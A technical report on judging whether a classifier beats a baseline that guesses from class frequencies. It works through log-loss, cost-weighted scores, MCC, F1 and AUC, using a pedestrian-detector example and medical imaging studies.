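# Comparing a classifier with the class-prior baseline: how to tell when a model does worse than guessing by class distribution

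## What guessing by class distribution means, and which distribution to use

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A class-prior baseline ignores the input and predicts from the class frequencies. Comparing the two shows whether the classifier's outputs are more useful than the class frequencies alone.

A trained classifier uses the input, so it should outperform a baseline that guesses from class frequencies alone. It can still do worse, most often when the data it is used on differ from its training data, and common measures such as accuracy can hide this. The result also depends on which class frequencies the baseline uses. On the same test data, a classifier can beat a baseline that uses the training set's class frequencies and lose to one that uses the frequencies found in deployment.

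### What a classifier outputs, and what a class prior is

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) describes the usual classifier as having two stages. The first computes a score for each class, which developers usually intend as the probability of that class given the input. The second uses the scores to make a decision, which may be a class label such as "pedestrian" or an action such as "brake". An evaluator can judge the output of either stage. Labels can be marked right or wrong, but evaluating probabilities requires a metric that depends on how much probability the classifier gave to the true class.

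The class prior is the share of each class in a stated population. The population must be stated because the same task can involve several, each with a different prior. For example, developers often train a car's pedestrian detector on equal numbers of frames with and without a pedestrian, so the prior for "pedestrian" in the training set is 50%. On the road where the car later drives, it may be 10%. This report calls these the training prior and the deployment prior.

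As Ferrer notes, a classifier's probabilities also reflect the class priors of its training data, unless the developers weighted the classes differently during training. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given input x is proportional to p(x|y)p(y), the likelihood of the input within the class times the class's prior. Suppose a pedestrian detector trained on a balanced set outputs 0.90 for a frame, and this is correct for that set. The frame is then nine times as likely to arise with a pedestrian as without one. On a road where one frame in ten shows a pedestrian, the prior odds are 1 to 9, which cancels the factor of nine, so the correct output for the same frame is 0.50.

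### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The joint distribution of inputs and classes, p(x, y), can be factored as p(y|x)p(x) or as p(x|y)p(y), and the three main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating class frequencies, concisely defines all three.

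In *covariate shift*, the inputs p(x) change while p(y|x), the probability of each class given an input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. Blurred images from a faulty camera and heavier fog than the designers allowed for are also covariate shifts. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of medical imaging, explains why such shifts can hurt a classifier even though p(y|x) is unchanged. A model fitted to a finite sample may have learned a simple rule that works where the training data were dense, and the new inputs may lie where they were sparse.

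In *label shift*, also called prior probability shift or prevalence shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates the problem with medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. During an epidemic, a larger share of chest X-rays shows pneumonia, but a lung with pneumonia looks much as it did before. Usage varies, and the 2025 review illustrates label shift with a new class added to the old ones. That problem is harder because neither a classifier nor a baseline limited to the old classes can predict the new one.

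In *concept shift*, the relation between input and class changes, so the same input can have a different correct class. The medical survey's example is a patchy, hazy pattern on a chest X-ray that radiologists might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

These kinds of shift often occur together. When a car moves from day to night driving, its camera frames get darker and it very likely encounters fewer pedestrians. Darkness alone may make the classifier fail badly, but it cannot make a constant prediction worse, because that prediction doesn't depend on the input. A change in class frequencies harms both the classifier and a baseline that uses the training prior, since both still reflect the old frequencies. Only a baseline that takes its frequencies from the deployment data avoids this problem, which is one reason it is so hard to beat after a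 shift.

### The same comparison in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have long faced the problem that a forecast can often be right without being any good. Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique*, a teaching page, gives the example of summer in Los Angeles, where a forecaster who announces "no rain" every day is right about 99% of the time if rain falls on one day in a hundred. Forecasters therefore report skill, which CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from Australian weather and climate researchers, defines as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The reference may be random chance, persistence (no change from the latest observation) or climatology (the long-run record). In the Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*, which covers official US outlooks, the usual reference is the 30-year average.

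A skill score is 0 for a forecast as good as the reference and 1 for a perfect forecast. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training resource for forecasters, says that a forecaster who scores below 0 might as well issue the reference forecast. The class prior serves as a baseline for a classifier as climatology does for a forecaster, so a classifier that does worse than guessing by class distribution is like a forecaster with negative skill.

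Much of the mathematics also comes from weather forecasting. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, trace the term "proper scoring rule" to Winkler and Murphy, who introduced it in 1968 for judging weather forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Under any such rule, a predictor without access to the input gets its best expected score by outputting the prior.

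Machine learning adopted the scores more readily than the practice of reporting a reference score beside them. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) noted that comparing models with class frequencies did not seem to be common practice, and warned that without this comparison nobody can solidly claim to predict better than guessing. In medicine, Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit*, list avoiding any comparison with null models among the common ways of exaggerating what an algorithm achieves. Adding the comparison takes a single division, as in *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models* (2025), a study of land-cover images that scales its probability scores so that 1 means no better than predicting the class prior for every pixel.

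### The forms of the baseline

If 100 of 1,000 frames from a car's camera show a pedestrian, someone who knows this 10% share can guess whether each frame shows one in several ways, without looking at any of them.

| Baseline | Output for each frame | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | "No pedestrian", always | 0.90 |
| Random guess in proportion to the prior | "Pedestrian" with probability 0.10, otherwise "no pedestrian" | 0.82 |
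| Uniform random guess | Either label with probability 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Constant probability | 0.10, always | Needs a probability score |

The guesser predicts "pedestrian" for a tenth of the frames and is right for a tenth of those. It predicts "no pedestrian" for the rest and is right for nine tenths of those, so its expected accuracy is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. In general, the expected accuracy is the sum of the squared class shares, which can never exceed the largest share. Guessing in proportion to the prior is therefore never more accurate than always guessing the majority class, and a research team that calls it "chance" is using the lower baseline. A pedestrian detector with an accuracy of 0.85 would beat that baseline but do worse than a program that always predicts "no pedestrian", which would have an accuracy of 0.90.

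The Python library scikit-learn provides all of these baselines in *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*. Its "most_frequent" option gives the most common class a probability of exactly 1 and every other class 0. This is the majority guess if only labels are scored, but it is a poor baseline for probabilities. Log-loss, the score used below, gives an infinite penalty when a class assigned a probability of 0 occurs, so any classifier that avoids exact zeros will beat this baseline, however poor its predictions. The "prior" option, the default since version 0.24, returns the class shares themselves and is the right choice for probabilities. DummyClassifier counts classes in the labels it is fitted on. These are usually the training labels, so an evaluator who wants the deployment prior needs to fit it on deployment labels instead.

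None of the figures in the table accounts for how much a missed pedestrian matters compared with a false alarm. Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, show that the best naive prediction depends on the loss from each kind of error as well as on the base rate, so if misses are serious enough, the best constant decision may be to flag every frame.

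### The running example

A classifier then runs on the same 1,000 frames. It outputs a pedestrian probability of 0.99 for the frames it flags and 0.01 for the rest.

| | Flagged (0.99) | Not flagged (0.01) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No pedestrian | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Suppose developers train a pedestrian detector on a balanced set, in which half the frames contain pedestrians. On 1,000 other frames, 100 of which contain pedestrians, it detects pedestrians in 50 and misses them in 50. It raises false alarms on 40 empty frames and correctly classifies the other 860 as empty.

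Log-loss is the average, over all frames, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true class. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. The classifier gave the true class a probability of 0.99 on 910 frames, for a loss of 0.010 nats each, and 0.01 on the other 90, for a loss of 4.605 nats each. The average loss is 0.424 nats.

### Training prior or deployment prior

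Suppose a share p of the frames shows a pedestrian and a baseline outputs the same probability q for all of them. Its log-loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p, q).

H(p) is the entropy of the class distribution, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). KL(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. With more than two classes, the sums run over all of them. The equation implies that no constant prediction can score below the entropy, that the deployment prior scores exactly the entropy, and that a training prior scores the entropy plus the divergence.

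For the 1,000 frames, p is 0.10, and the deployment prior's log loss equals the entropy, 0.325 nats. The balanced training prior, q = 0.50, has a log loss of 0.693, which is 0.368 higher. The classifier's log loss is 0.424, so it does better than the training prior but worse than the deployment prior.

The score of the first baseline, the training prior, depends on how the developers happened to compose the training set. If pedestrians had made up 30% of the training frames, the training prior would have scored 0.441 and the classifier would have narrowly beaten it. At any share between about 1.7% and 28%, the training prior beats the classifier, even though the classifier's outputs on the road are the same in all these cases.

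Published work uses both references. *Probabilistic supervised learning* recommends the relative frequencies in the training data, and treats this as equivalent to comparing with the entropy of the training labels. The two are equivalent only if the class frequencies don't change. If pedestrians make up 30% of the training data but 10% of cases on the road, the entropy of the training labels is 0.611 nats, but the training prior scores 0.441 on the road. A classifier that scores 0.5 would therefore beat the entropy but do worse than the training prior. Ferrer uses the priors of the evaluation data, or those the evaluator expects in deployment.

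The training prior is the prediction developers could have made at release from their label counts alone, without a model. Neither the prior nor the classifier has used deployment labels, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and a classifier that does better has added information beyond the counts. The comparison is weak when the training set was artificially balanced. Developers who collect equal numbers of frames with and without pedestrians don't believe that half of all road frames contain a pedestrian, so beating the 50% guess doesn't show that the classifier improves on what they already knew.

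Comparing a classifier with the deployment prior shows whether its probabilities, as they stand, are more useful than the overall class frequency. In the example, a user who knew the 10% figure and quoted it for every frame would have better probabilities than the classifier supplies. Taking the frequency from the test labels gives this baseline an unfair advantage, but a slight one when the test set is large. With two classes, fitting the share to n labels improves the baseline's score by about 1/(2n) nats on average, which is 0.0005 for 1,000 frames, against a gap of 0.099 between the classifier and the deployment prior. A more serious objection is that nobody knew the deployment frequency beforehand, although often somebody had a fair estimate from traffic counts or last year's hospital records. A prior from such an independent source makes a good third reference because it uses no test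 labels and does not inherit the training set's class proportions.

A classifier can do worse than the deployment prior and still have learned something about pedestrians. Here, 50 of the 90 flagged frames contain a pedestrian, compared with only 50 of the other 910. The flags are therefore informative, but the stated probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are far too confident. Conversely, Ferrer and Ramos point out that a system that always outputs the prior is perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the observed frequencies, but gives the user no information about any particular input.

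Sometimes the test set matches neither population. An evaluator may have a balanced test set and want a result for a road with 10% pedestrians. Ferrer's solution is to average the loss within each class, then weight the class averages by the prior expected in deployment. The example classifier's average loss is 2.308 nats on frames with a pedestrian and 0.214 on frames without. Weighting these averages 10 to 90 recovers the overall loss of 0.424. Weighting them equally gives 1.261, compared with 0.693 for the prior in a balanced population. On a quiet road with 1% pedestrians, the classifier scores 0.235 and the prior 0.056. The classifier does worse than the prior in all three populations, and by the largest factor where pedestrians are rarest, because the constant guess is almost always nearly right there. The reweighting assumes label shift, meaning that each class looks the same in both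 populations. If the quiet road is also dark, the two class averages will not apply there.

### One prior for each slice

So far we have treated the deployment data as a single pool. Real test sets usually combine data from several hospitals, cameras, seasons or times of day, and the class frequencies may differ widely among them. The part of the test data that comes from one such condition is usually called a *slice*.

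*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) shows that pooling data from places with different climates can make forecasts with no skill appear skilful. Its thought experiment uses two small islands where no forecast can do better than quoting the island's long-run record. Temperatures vary around a mean of +α on the first island and −α on the second, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, and the event to forecast is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α and drew the forecasts at random from each island's own record, so the true skill was always zero. Three standard skill scores, calculated on the pooled data, were nevertheless positive and rose as α grew.

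The cause is the reference forecast, the pooled climatology, which is 0.5 because the event happens on half of all days in the pool. That figure fits neither island. At α = 1 the event happens on about 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. A forecaster who always forecasts each island's own frequency has a mean squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the pooled climatology, so the Brier skill score (1 minus the ratio of the two errors) is about 0.47. That would be a respectable score, but beyond the two frequencies the forecaster only needs to know which island the forecast is for.

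Hamill and Juras also found the effect in real forecasts. They scored 25 winters of US rainfall forecasts with the equitable threat score, a measure for yes/no forecasts that discounts hits expected by chance. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all grid points, but about 0.28 when they sorted the points into six groups by how often heavy rain falls there, scored each group and averaged the results.

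An image classifier can infer from an image which group it came from, and groups can have different class distributions. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that ranked images by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the pooled test set. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Another network correctly identified the source of more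 than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals.

Their counts also allow the comparison in log-loss. Together the two collections hold 154,516 images, 10.3% of them positive, and predicting that pooled rate for every image scores 0.331 nats. A predictor that outputs 34.2% for every Mount Sinai image and 1.2% for every NIH image scores 0.224 nats, about a third lower, even though it cannot distinguish positive from negative images within either hospital.

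Zech and colleagues tested whether networks that can recognise the hospital also use it to predict pneumonia. They built training cohorts with 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changing only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the networks did better than with the balanced cohort on new pooled data from the same two hospitals, but not on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. This would be expected if the networks had learned each hospital's rate along with the signs of disease. The within-hospital figures were well above 0.5, which shows that the networks had learned some signs of disease.

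The baseline should include whatever the user already knows without the classifier. A radiologist at Mount Sinai knows where she works, and a car's clock can distinguish night from day. A model should get credit for extracting such information only if the user has no other way of knowing it. The same rule limits how fine the slices can be. If every frame formed its own slice, the "prior" would be the correct answer and no classifier could do better, so an evaluator should define slices only by conditions that the user can establish without the classifier or the labels.

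Sometimes the baseline should be computed separately for each person. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed studies that predict people's mood or stress from phones and other sensors. About 77% of these studies compared their algorithm with a baseline for the whole population. Yet always guessing each person's own average mood explained over 80% of the variance of some mood measures. DeMasi and colleagues propose reporting each participant's "user lift", the error of the personal baseline minus the error of the model. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* reports a similar pattern in seven mobile-health datasets, where guesses from a user's own history did better than guesses from the pooled records. In four of the seven, the best simple guess was the user's last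 answer, which forecasters call the persistence baseline.

Once each slice has its own prior, the evaluator has to combine the results, and Hamill and Juras offer two ways. The first is to add up the baseline's losses, using each slice's own prior, and compare the total with the classifier's. A classifier that only predicts each slice's prior then scores zero, as it should, but slices with more uncertain outcomes count more. In the X-ray data, Mount Sinai supplies 27% of the images and 79% of the baseline's total log-loss, so a combined score would mostly reflect performance on Mount Sinai's images. The second way is to compute a skill score within each slice and average the scores, weighted by the number of samples. Every image then counts equally, but the average can be unstable because the baseline's loss is tiny where positives are rare, and a few confident mistakes there can make the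 score hugely negative. For a safety question, it is better to report the slice scores separately, because either combined score can hide a slice where the classifier does worse than the baseline.

Small slices limit this approach. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a study at four centres, the share of images with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) ranged from 4.3% at one centre to 32.9% at another, so a single prior would fit neither. For pulmonary edema, however, one centre had a single positive case among 299 and another had none among 79. A prior of zero taken from the test labels has zero loss by construction, so no classifier can beat it and the ratio of a classifier's loss to it is undefined. Hamill and Juras recommend estimating the frequencies from a long independent record or, failing that, by cross-validation, which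 keeps the cases used to estimate the prior separate from those used for testing. They also recommend first running the climatological forecasts themselves through the scoring code, and trusting the procedure only if those forecasts show no skill.

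## Scoring decisions against the best constant decision

When a classifier outputs a decision, such as whether to brake, the right baseline is the best single decision a program could make for every input without looking at any. The comparison needs only four counts, which in the running example are 50 true positives (TP), 50 false negatives (FN, or misses), 40 false positives (FP, or false alarms) and 860 true negatives (TN). P is the number of frames with a pedestrian, N is the number without, and p is the share with one. The miss rate FN/P is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate FP/N is 0.044.

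A program that ignores the input can still reach some score on any metric built from these counts. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) works out this score for about twenty metrics. Its guesser picks some fraction of the cases at random and labels them positive, and the baseline for a metric is the best expected score over all fractions. For most metrics, the best fraction is all or none, or every fraction does equally well. A follow-up, *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023), proves that no other method that ignores the input has a better expected score, provided the metric doesn't depend on the order of the cases.

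A classifier can beat the baseline on a metric and still make more than twice as many errors as always guessing the majority class, because on several popular metrics the majority guess scores no higher than a coin toss.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, (TP + TN)/(P + N), and the majority guess scores max(p, 1 − p). In the running example, the classifier scores 0.91 with 90 errors, and the majority guess scores 0.90 with 100 errors. The gap is small enough that chance might explain it.

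Accuracy shows when a classifier does worse than the majority guess, but only if the evaluator reports the accuracy of both. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give a worked example close to the one here. Their detector catches 80 of 100 positives and raises false alarms on 90 of 900 negatives. Its accuracy is 0.890, just below the 0.900 of the majority guess.

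A change in class frequencies can raise a classifier's accuracy and still leave it worse than always guessing the majority class. Baygin and colleagues held a detector's miss rate at 0.20 and its false-alarm rate at 0.10 while lowering the share of positives from 0.5 to 0.001, which is pure label shift. The detector's accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900. Over the same range, the accuracy of the majority guess rises from 0.500 to 0.999, and the guess is more accurate than the detector once fewer than one case in nine is positive.

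Accuracy also gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, show that choosing the most accurate classifier minimises harm when both errors are equally harmful, but they doubt that this often holds. In prostate cancer screening, a false alarm can lead to needless treatment with lasting side effects, and a miss can lead to death. Accuracy is still the usual choice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy made up more than 50% of the metrics for binary classifiers at two of them. At the third, a health conference, the area under the ROC curve was the most common metric.

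### Normalised expected cost

The remedy is to assign a cost to each error. Ferrer defines the expected cost as the sum of c(i, j) × P(i) × R(i, j) over every pairing of a true class i with a decision j. Here c(i, j) is the cost of making decision j when the true class is i, P(i) is the prior of class i, and R(i, j) is the share of class i for which the system made decision j. The formula works for any number of classes, and the decisions need not be classes. For example, a doctor looking at a brain scan might choose between surgery, sending the patient home and ordering more tests.

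With two classes, let a false alarm cost 1, a miss cost r, and a correct decision nothing. The classifier's total cost is then r·FN + FP. A program that never flags pays r·P and a program that always flags pays N. One that flags a random fraction of the frames pays, on average, a mixture of those two amounts, so it cannot do better than the cheaper of them. The best decision without the input is therefore a constant one, and the normalised expected cost is

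(r·FN + FP) / min(r·P, N).

The score is 0 for perfect decisions and 1 for the best constant decision. If it is above 1, the user would do better to ignore the classifier.

When misses and false alarms count equally, the classifier in the running example scores 90/100 = 0.90. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the classifier's weighted error is 50 × 20 + 40 = 1,040. Never braking would give 2,000 and always braking 900, so the score becomes 1,040/900 = 1.16. The same decisions are now worse than always braking, even though they narrowly beat the majority guess on accuracy.

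A little algebra gives the whole range of cost ratios at which a classifier is worth using. It costs less than never flagging if r·TP > FP, and less than always flagging if r·FN < TN. Both hold when

FP/TP < r < TN/FN.

The classifier in the running example beats the best constant decision at cost ratios from 0.8 to 17.2, and the detector of Baygin and colleagues does so from 1.1 to 40.5. At equal costs that detector does worse than the majority guess, but at a ratio of 20 it costs 490, compared with 900 for always flagging. Whether either classifier is better than guessing therefore depends on the cost ratio.

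Ferrer shows that in the two-class case the class prior and the costs combine into a single number, a = r·P/N, which is the cost of missing every positive divided by the cost of raising a false alarm on every negative. If a is at most 1, the normalised expected cost is the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate divided by a. If a is 1 or more, it is a times the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate. Doubling the cost of a miss therefore has the same effect as doubling the odds of meeting a pedestrian.

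An evaluator can use this to estimate how a classifier would score on another population. On a quiet road where 1% of frames show a pedestrian, the classifier from the running example would score 0.72 at a cost ratio of 20, clearly beating the best constant decision. At equal costs it would score 4.9, meaning it makes nearly five times as many errors as never braking. On the busier road, where 10% of frames show a pedestrian, it wins at equal costs and loses at a cost ratio of 20. Like the reweighted log-loss above, the calculation assumes that pedestrians and empty road look the same in both places.

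### Why chance-corrected scores can miss the loss

Many evaluators distrust accuracy when one class is rare, and turn to scores for which guessing has a fixed value. Three are common.

- Balanced accuracy is the average of TP/P and TN/N. Any constant guess scores 0.5.
- Cohen's kappa is (A − E)/(1 − E). A is the accuracy, and E is the accuracy expected from a guesser who flags as many cases as the classifier did, but at random: E = (P·(TP + FP) + N·(FN + TN))/(P + N)². A constant guess scores 0.
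- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between true labels and decisions, (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√(P·N·(TP + FP)·(FN + TN)). For a constant guess it is 0/0 and so undefined, but a random guess that uses both labels scores 0 on average.

The running example scores 0.728, 0.477 and 0.478, all well above these values, but a much worse classifier can also score well above them. In one row of Ferrer's table for 900 negatives and 100 positives, the classifier has 225 false alarms and 25 misses. That is 250 errors, while the majority guess makes 100. Its accuracy is therefore 0.75 against 0.90 for the majority guess, and its normalised expected cost at equal costs is 2.5. Yet its MCC is 0.33, its balanced accuracy is 0.75 and its kappa is 0.26.

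This happens because kappa compares the classifier with a guesser who flags the same number of cases, 300, at random. That guesser has an expected accuracy of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66, which the classifier beats with 0.75. But 0.66 is a low standard, because only 100 cases are positive, so flagging 300 produces at least 200 false positives. Since the guesser flags too many cases as well, kappa largely discounts the excess flags that make the classifier do worse than the best constant decision.

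For MCC, Ferrer rearranges the formula into

MCC = √(P·N / ((TP + FP)·(FN + TN))) × (1 − B),

where B is the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate. B is also the normalised expected cost at r = N/P, the cost ratio at which never flagging and always flagging cost the same. The square root is positive, so MCC is negative exactly when this balanced cost exceeds 1. Balanced accuracy equals 1 − B/2 and falls below 0.5 at the same point. Kappa turns negative there too, because its numerator is also a positive multiple of TP·TN − FP·FN. All three scores therefore test the classifier at one cost ratio, which the test set's class counts determine. With 10% positives a miss counts as 9 false alarms, and with 1% it counts as 99.

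The classifier with 250 errors beats both constants for cost ratios between 3 and 27, a range that includes 9 but not 1. In general, the range runs from FP/TP to TN/FN, and it exists exactly when TP·TN is greater than FP·FN. A positive MCC therefore shows that the decisions would be useful at some cost ratio, though not necessarily the actual user's. A negative MCC is strong evidence of failure, since the classifier then loses to a constant decision at every cost ratio. When Baygin and colleagues lowered the share of positives to 0.001, balanced accuracy stayed at 0.850 and MCC was still positive, at 0.074, even though the detector was making about 100 times as many errors as a program that never flags.

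The biostatisticians Chicco and Jurman concluded in 2020 that all scientific communities should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) quotes their conclusion but takes no side and holds that no metric is perfect. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the usual argument for MCC, which is that it uses all four counts and doesn't overstate performance on imbalanced data as accuracy does. *SoftMCC* (2026) points to recent studies in which MCC was often more reliable than accuracy when one class was rare, but adds that the choice of metric must depend on the class frequencies and on how the threshold is set.

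These arguments concern a different problem. In another scenario from Baygin and colleagues, 100 of 10,000 people have a disease. A rule that never reports it has an accuracy of 0.990, while a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 patients but raises 495 false alarms has 0.949. Most doctors would want the model, and it has the higher balanced accuracy, at 0.875 against 0.500. It also has the lower expected cost if missing a patient is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. The case for MCC or balanced accuracy rests, in effect, on the belief that errors on the rare class are especially serious. That belief is often correct, but giving a cost ratio makes it explicit, so other people can dispute the number.

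Ferrer also objects that the square root in the MCC formula depends on how often the classifier flags a case, which is neither good nor bad in itself. For example, two classifiers that each make 450 errors on a set with 500 cases of each class have the same balanced accuracy, but the MCC is 0.10 if the errors are split evenly between the two kinds and 0.23 if they are all of one kind. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, advise against MCC altogether, and against the F scores too.

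### F1 and the always-positive guess

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, TP/(TP + FP), and recall, TP/P, which equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). The best constant guess for F1 is to flag everything. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The majority guess is not a useful reference when positives are rare, because it never flags anything and so scores 0. In the running example, flagging everything scores 0.182 and the classifier scores 0.526.

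This reference value varies between datasets. Among the eight public datasets that van de Bijl and colleagues examined, it ranges from 0.209 for a bank's marketing records, where 11.7% of cases are positive, to 0.629 for a set of heart patients, where 45.9% are. An F1 of 0.5 would be respectable on the bank's data but worse than the best constant decision on the patients' data. F1 alone doesn't show this difference because its formula leaves out true negatives. In a table by Baygin and colleagues, a classifier with 90 true positives, 10 misses and 10 false alarms has an F1 of 0.900 whether there are no true negatives or 10,000. Flagging everything would score 0.952 in the first situation and 0.020 in the second.

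F1 is a poor indicator of whether a classifier does worse than the majority guess, even when compared with the right reference value. Ferrer's classifier with 250 errors does worse than the majority guess, but its F1 of 0.38 is twice the constant's value. The same table has three classifiers that each make 90 errors on the 1,000 cases, like the one in the running example, and so have an accuracy of 0.91. Their F1 is 0.69 if all the errors are false alarms, 0.55 if half are false alarms and half are misses, and 0.18 if all are misses.

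F1 can also give a false warning. Suppose a cautious detector finds only 5 of the 100 pedestrians but never raises a false alarm. It makes 95 errors, fewer than the majority guess, but its F1 is 0.095, about half the F1 of flagging everything. Van de Bijl and colleagues argue that a model should beat the baseline on every such metric, including those it was not tuned for, and they count a failure as a major warning sign. This seems too strict for F1. If a miss matters no more than a false alarm, the cautious detector is better than any constant decision. It is worse than always flagging only if a miss is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

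### Areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves

Ranking metrics evaluate a classifier's scores rather than its decisions. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the ranking measure from the X-ray study above, counts a tie between a positive and a negative case as half a correct ranking. A constant output ties every pair, so its AUC is 0.5. The classifier in the running example has only two output values, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, 0.728.

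Evaluators usually compute the area under the precision-recall curve as average precision. They lower the threshold one score at a time, multiply the precision at each step by the gain in recall since the last step, and add up the products. A constant output has one step, with recall 1 and precision p, so its average precision is p. In the running example, flagging the 0.99 frames gives a recall of 0.5 at a precision of 0.556, and flagging the rest raises recall to 1 at a precision of 0.10. The average precision is 0.328, compared with 0.10 for the constant output.

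Average precision depends on the class prior, unlike AUC. Baygin and colleagues kept the scores of each class the same and lowered the share of positives from 50% to 1%. AUC was 0.866 both times, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A user can see from that drop, but not from AUC, that flags on the rarer class will often be wrong. But 0.354 is still far above the reference of 0.01, so average precision doesn't show that the classifier does worse than the majority guess either.

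Neither area reveals such a loss, because neither depends on the system's threshold. Suppose a detector scores every pedestrian frame higher than every empty one, but all its scores are above 0.5. Both areas equal 1, yet with a threshold of 0.5 the car would brake at every frame, and its accuracy would be 0.10. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, describe AUC as the expected performance of an ideally calibrated version of the scores, whereas a clinic has to use the actual scores.

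A high AUC does not even guarantee that some threshold will beat the majority guess. Suppose the detector with 20 misses and 90 false alarms outputs only two values, which gives it an AUC of 0.85. Its developers can flag nothing, flag the 170 cases with the higher value, or flag everything, making 100, 110 or 900 errors. If misses and false alarms count equally, none of these options beats the majority guess, which is to flag nothing.

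AUC suits a different kind of task, in which someone must choose a fixed number of people. In the *Consequentialist Critique*, Flores and colleagues give the example of choosing patients for a limited number of intensive-care beds. Flagging nobody or everybody is not an option there, so the natural baseline is to choose at random, which gives an expected AUC of 0.5.

### A ratio above 1 is a fault in the decision stage

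A developer who can move the threshold can set it so high that the system flags nothing, or so low that it flags everything. One of these is the best constant decision, which has a normalised expected cost of 1. A system with a higher cost is therefore making worse decisions than its own scores allow, and Ferrer concludes that the step from scores to decisions has gone wrong.

In the running example, suppose a frame contains a pedestrian with true probability q. Braking has an expected loss of 1 − q and not braking has an expected loss of r·q, so the car should brake when q exceeds 1/(1 + r), which is 0.048 for r = 20. The classifier outputs 0.01 for the 910 frames it doesn't flag, so a car following this rule drives on. But 50 of those frames, or 5.5%, contain a pedestrian, which is above the threshold. Driving on gives a loss of 50 × 20 = 1,000, while braking would have given 860. This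 difference of 140 comes from the wrong probability, not the rule, and it accounts for the entire gap between the classifier's total loss of 1,040 and the 900 from always braking.

A ratio above 1 may mean that the probabilities are wrong, that the developers set the threshold for different costs, or that they left it at 0.5 out of habit. In each case, the ratio doesn't prove whether the scores are good or useless. Because the classifier here has only two output values, the lowest ratio it can reach at r = 20 is 1.00, which it gets by braking at every frame.

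Finer scores can lower the cost further because they offer more thresholds to choose from. Baygin and colleagues simulated a test set of 2,000 cases with the same 10% of positives and the same cost ratio of 20. Always flagging cost 900 per 1,000 cases, while a threshold of 0.5 cost 414. A threshold of 0.353, chosen to minimise cost on separate validation data, reduced this to 279.5, a ratio of 0.31 to the cost of always flagging. The threshold with the highest F1 had the highest cost of the five they tried, at 473.5. A threshold chosen to give a recall of at least 0.95 on the validation data did slightly better than the cost-minimising one, at 274.0. The best threshold on one sample need not be the best on the next, so a ratio no higher than 1 is guaranteed only on the data used to tune the threshold.

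### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers make the same comparison with net benefit. For n patients and a threshold probability t, above which a doctor would treat, it is

TP/n − (t/(1 − t)) × FP/n.

The factor t/(1 − t) equals 1/r, the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss. In the running example at r = 20, t is 0.048 and the classifier's net benefit is 0.050 − 0.040/20 = 0.048. Never flagging has a net benefit of 0, and always flagging has 0.100 − 0.900/20 = 0.055.

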